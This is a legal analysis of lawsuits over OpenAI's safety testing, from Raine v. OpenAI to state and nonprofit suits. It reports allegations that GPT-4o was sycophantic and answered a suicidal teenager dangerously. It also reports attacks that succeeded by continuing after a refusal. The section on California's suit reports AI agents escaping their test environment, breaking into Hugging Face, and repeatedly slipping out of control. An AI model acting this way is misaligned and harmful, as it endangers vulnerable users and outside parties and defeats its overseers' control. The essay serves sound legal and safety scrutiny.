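### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They claim strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death.

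One of the Raines' two arguments about testing is that OpenAI did too little of it. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, they allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, "according to reports". They also allege that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming.

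The health-advice company is in a similar position, since it also spent a week on red teaming. But the single week in the allegation may cover only the final tests by OpenAI's preparedness team. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, about two months before the launch. The Raines quote the preparedness team's admission that the process was "squeezed", but they also explain that the team evaluates catastrophic risks, and another month spent on those might not have shown how the model treats a suicidal teenager.

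OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times between its launch in May 2024 and Raine's death. One of those updates might have introduced a fault that even a perfect test at launch could not have caught. The Raines' lawyers would have a better case on causation if they could show what OpenAI tested before each update.

The other argument is that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test. The Raines argue that it built a product for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with isolated prompts. They cite the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published in August 2025. According to PPC Land's report on the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm when testers sent a single message and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. In a passage that Tech Policy Press quotes, the Raines accuse the company of having "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

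This seems a much stronger argument than the one about the week, because it identifies a specific missing test and gives a result for it. It also fits the experiments in which attackers succeeded by continuing after a refusal. Still, the drop from 100% to 73.5% may not be due to length alone. OpenAI based its newer tests on difficult conversations with real users, so the tests probably got harder as well as longer. To separate the two effects, an expert could send some of the same difficult requests alone and others at the end of a long conversation.

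The Raines also contrast the accuracy OpenAI reported for its moderation software with a single failure. OpenAI had said the software, which scores messages for risk, detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. It flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages but gave the last photograph he sent a risk score of 0%. One miss can't disprove an average, and a figure for one kind of content may not apply to another. But the miss does show jurors why a high average offers little reassurance when the same user sends hundreds of messages.

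OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both points are mainly about causation and don't rebut the complaint about single-message tests, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between.

In their amended complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI relaxed safeguards in the months before their son's death. Their lawyers now describe this as intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, a change that Ostrovsky (2025) reports could increase the damages. According to Gizmodo, the family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, expects to show a jury that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release.

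### The suits that followed

Other plaintiffs soon made similar claims. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes cases from November 2025 alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, gives more detail about testing. Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his religious delusions before the attempt. His lawyers compare the alleged week of testing for GPT-4o with the more than six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. They also cite someone involved in the GPT-4 tests, who said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

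That last detail is useful evidence of what a longer test can find, but it concerns dangerous abilities in a different model, and the complaint takes it from a newspaper's unnamed source. Lines also relies on testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's case against Altman. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said there that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, but hers was also about a different model.

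Lines also claims negligent undertaking, a claim based on voluntary promises to protect others. His lawyers quote OpenAI's public statements that it tests models in secure environments and has become "increasingly cautious" in releasing them. To succeed, he would probably have to show that he relied on these statements or that they made him less safe.

Complaints also need to be read critically. This one's section on jurisdiction refers to OpenAI causing "fatal injury", although Lines is alive, so some of the text may come from an earlier case.

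In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, brought one, and two adults who say ChatGPT caused them to suffer psychosis brought the others. The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The announcement is mostly about design and inadequate safeguards, but the group's founder accuses OpenAI of treating the public "like guinea pigs", which is in effect a claim that the company left testing to its customers.

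Tech Justice Law expects the three suits to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a San Francisco court proceeding that handles related suits together. Many plaintiffs could then support their claims about testing with the same internal records and experts, which none of them could easily pay for alone.

State governments have also sued. Florida filed first, suing OpenAI on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. EPIC, a privacy group, says the state is asking for a judgment that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida's consumers.

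Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The main standard in these cases is the company's own marketing, so test results matter mostly because they may contradict it.

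### When the testing itself causes harm

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that testing itself created the danger. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for experiments and did not supervise them properly. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while telling the public that it tested under strict control.

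Under the EU's Code of Practice, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so removing safeguards isn't careless in itself. Removing them makes the test more informative, but it also makes an escape more dangerous. A standard for adversarial testing should therefore cover containment and supervision as well as attacks and scoring. The health-advice company would face a small version of this problem if it tested a chatbot connected to a real pharmacy, because a successful attack could order real medicine.

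California also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran and what it counted as losing control. A rival that reported five such events might be safer, or it might have run fewer tests or missed most of the events.

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. It doesn't claim negligence. This approach makes sense for a government that wants to change how a company behaves, because the state doesn't have to prove that a particular person was injured and can ask for penalties and court orders. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports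 that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

Hugging Face could bring its own negligence claim, but it might face a different obstacle, because the duty of care is narrower for purely financial losses and much of the damage from a break-in is staff time and lost business. A court would still have to consider reasonableness in the nuisance case, so evidence about how other developers contain their tests could matter there too.

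OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs is an argument from industry custom, which may not help OpenAI much. If every lab knew about the problem, the danger was foreseeable, and American courts can find a whole industry negligent.

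### The nonprofits' broader case

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies four days before California filed its suit. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* mentions the same July incident and other cases of agents acting without permission. It asks for a court order and does not seek damages.

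The plaintiffs rely on the companies' own warnings. They quote the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They argue from such statements that the companies know of the danger and have no reliable way to control it.

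California argues that OpenAI tested badly, which leaves open that a company could test well. The nonprofits argue that better red-teaming would not solve the problem, because nobody understands these systems well enough to make them safe. If a judge accepted the nonprofits' argument, even an excellent testing record might do little to help a defendant, and might further prove that it had found problems.

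Unlike California, the nonprofits must also have lost money or property because of the practice, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. They may meet this requirement, because California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to deal with a threat to its mission. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry on the basis of forecasts, even if the industry made them.

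### What plaintiffs measure the testing against

Plaintiffs who have no agreed testing standard use whatever comparison they can find.

| Benchmark | Example | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own policies and promises | California's claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies | The policy went further than reasonable care required. |
| The company's earlier practice | Six months of testing for GPT-4 and one week for GPT-4o | The models and the tests were different. |
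| Another company's decision | Google's refusal to release LaMDA | One cautious firm doesn't make a custom. |
| A later, better test | The results for conversations of several turns | Nobody used that test when the product came out. |
| Safeguards elsewhere in the product | ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics, but kept talking to Raine | Lyrics are easier to recognise than a person in crisis. |
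| An official framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The framework is voluntary and doesn't say how much to test. |

The company's own promises are the easiest of these to use, because the plaintiff doesn't need an expert to explain them. Some also have legal force. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico, describes a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI accepted an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its framework when it released a coding model it had rated a high cybersecurity risk.

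But many promises are too vague to test. Hurwitz and Lu offer a comparison from lawsuits over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. An engineering standard divides driving automation into numbered levels, so lawyers can ask which level the name implied. Red teaming has no such levels, so a promise of "rigorous red teaming" can mean almost anything.

The 73.5% result shows that OpenAI could test multi-turn conversations by August 2025, but the plaintiffs need to show that a careful developer would have done so before May 2024. That may not be too difficult, because testing longer conversations was hardly a new idea then and people already used chatbots that way. A judge would also have to decide whether the later test counts as a safety improvement made after the accident, which plaintiffs generally can't use to prove negligence. Some federal courts have treated tests and investigations differently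 from repairs, because a test alone doesn't make a product safer. California doesn't apply the restriction to strict product liability claims.

The testing allegations in these cases depend very little on official standards, partly because OpenAI released GPT-4o 18 months before ISO and IEC published their document on testing AI. The new standards will be more relevant to products released from now on, but a developer could follow most of them and still test only single messages.

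### Why a red-team report helps both sides

A red-team report can prove that a company looked for problems and that it knew about the ones it found. What the company did next usually determines which matters more.

An example from outside AI is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A boy suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company could have fixed it cheaply, but it sold the car anyway. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In California, these require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and consciously disregarding other people's safety can count as malice. The crash tests made it look as though Ford had known about the danger and accepted it, rather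 than just been careless.

This is why Edelson's claim that OpenAI's safety team objected matters. If a jury believes that managers read a specific warning and overruled it, the case is also about that decision, not only about whether one week of testing was long enough. A company can defend a decision to accept a risk, but it needs a record of who made the decision and why.

The hard question is often how specific a warning has to be. Suppose the health-advice company's testers had reported that the chatbot gave a dose to someone who claimed to be a doctor. A developer blocked that claim, but six months later a patient got a dose by mentioning a nurse. The company would say it fixed the problem its testers found, while the patient would say the report revealed a general weakness, that the chatbot acts on claims it can't check, and the company fixed only one example of it. A good report would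 describe both the example and the suspected general weakness, which would make the product easier to fix but also give the company broader notice.

Lawyers can also misuse a number from a report. Suppose three of the company's 500 risky questions drew dangerous answers, and patients ask 100,000 questions a year. A lawyer might multiply 0.6% by 100,000 and tell the jury that the company knowingly accepted 600 dangerous answers. The calculation would be wrong because the testers chose unusually risky questions, but the company would have trouble explaining this if its report said only "failure rate: 0.6%". Stating what the test set represents would protect the company and inform its engineers.

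The dates of published admissions matter too. Lines's lawyers quote OpenAI's statement that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges". OpenAI published the statement in August 2025, five months after his suicide attempt, so it doesn't by itself show what the company knew at the time of the attempt. For anyone injured after it was published, the statement is strong evidence that OpenAI knew its safeguards were less reliable in longer exchanges.

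### What companies write down and can keep secret

Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A company may therefore try to keep test reports secret by involving its lawyers. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a separate rule protects much of what a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. An engineer who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose can't refuse to say so just because she also told a lawyer.

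Courts have dealt with a similar problem in computer security. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to write a report. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. Ordinary red teaming before a release looks even more like routine business, so sending the report to a lawyer probably wouldn't protect it from disclosure. A separate investigation done after an accident to prepare for a lawsuit would have a better chance. California courts don't recognise a special privilege for a company's honest self-criticism.

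Trying to preserve privilege can make products less safe. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to make recommendations and limited which employees could see the findings. The same practices would be especially harmful in red teaming, because developers need the exact prompts and settings to reproduce a jailbreak, and other teams can't learn from a failure that someone mentioned only on the phone.

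Sharing a report is also risky, because a company can lose attorney–client privilege by showing a protected document to outsiders. That gives developers a reason to tell independent evaluators less, just as some developers have begun to give them more access. Hurwitz and Lu add that standards for a company's internal processes will increase the burden of discovery, since lawyers will go through documents and audit trails to argue about compliance. They also expect more disputes over spoliation, the destruction of evidence or failure to keep it. For an AI product, the relevant evidence includes the old version of the model and its filters, which a company might normally overwrite.

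Disclosure is already in dispute in the California case, where the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri told Boone that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for keeping successful attacks secret, but a judge can issue a protective order, which lets lawyers and experts see a document without making it public.

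A standard that listed the records every tester must keep would weaken the incentive to write nothing down. A company with no log can now say that firms document their tests in different ways. If the standard required a log of prompts, settings, results and follow-up decisions, not having one would itself look careless.

### Questions that no court has decided

No court has yet ruled in a reported decision on how much adversarial testing a chatbot developer must do before a release. In Garcia, the judge only allowed a negligence claim over a chatbot to survive an early motion, when she had to assume the alleged facts were true. She was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which would have given it constitutional protection. Another court could decide differently, and a developer with a strong free-speech defence might never have to explain its testing.

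Causation is just as unsettled. In the Raine case, the later result suggests that a test of long conversations would have exposed the failure, but it does not suggest that OpenAI would have changed the model or that the change would have prevented the death. A jury would also have to weigh the user's own decisions and other circumstances in the user's life.

Courts have also not decided which version of a changing product matters. Someone injured in March 2025 could criticise the tests before the original launch, the tests before the latest update, or the lack of monitoring in between.

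California's case also raises the question of what a developer owes outsiders while a model is still in the laboratory. If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to follow rules for containing its tests before any standards body has agreed on such rules. The private cases may produce less law. Hurwitz and Lu warn that early settlements like the one in Garcia mean precedents develop more slowly, even as companies change their practices to avoid further suits.
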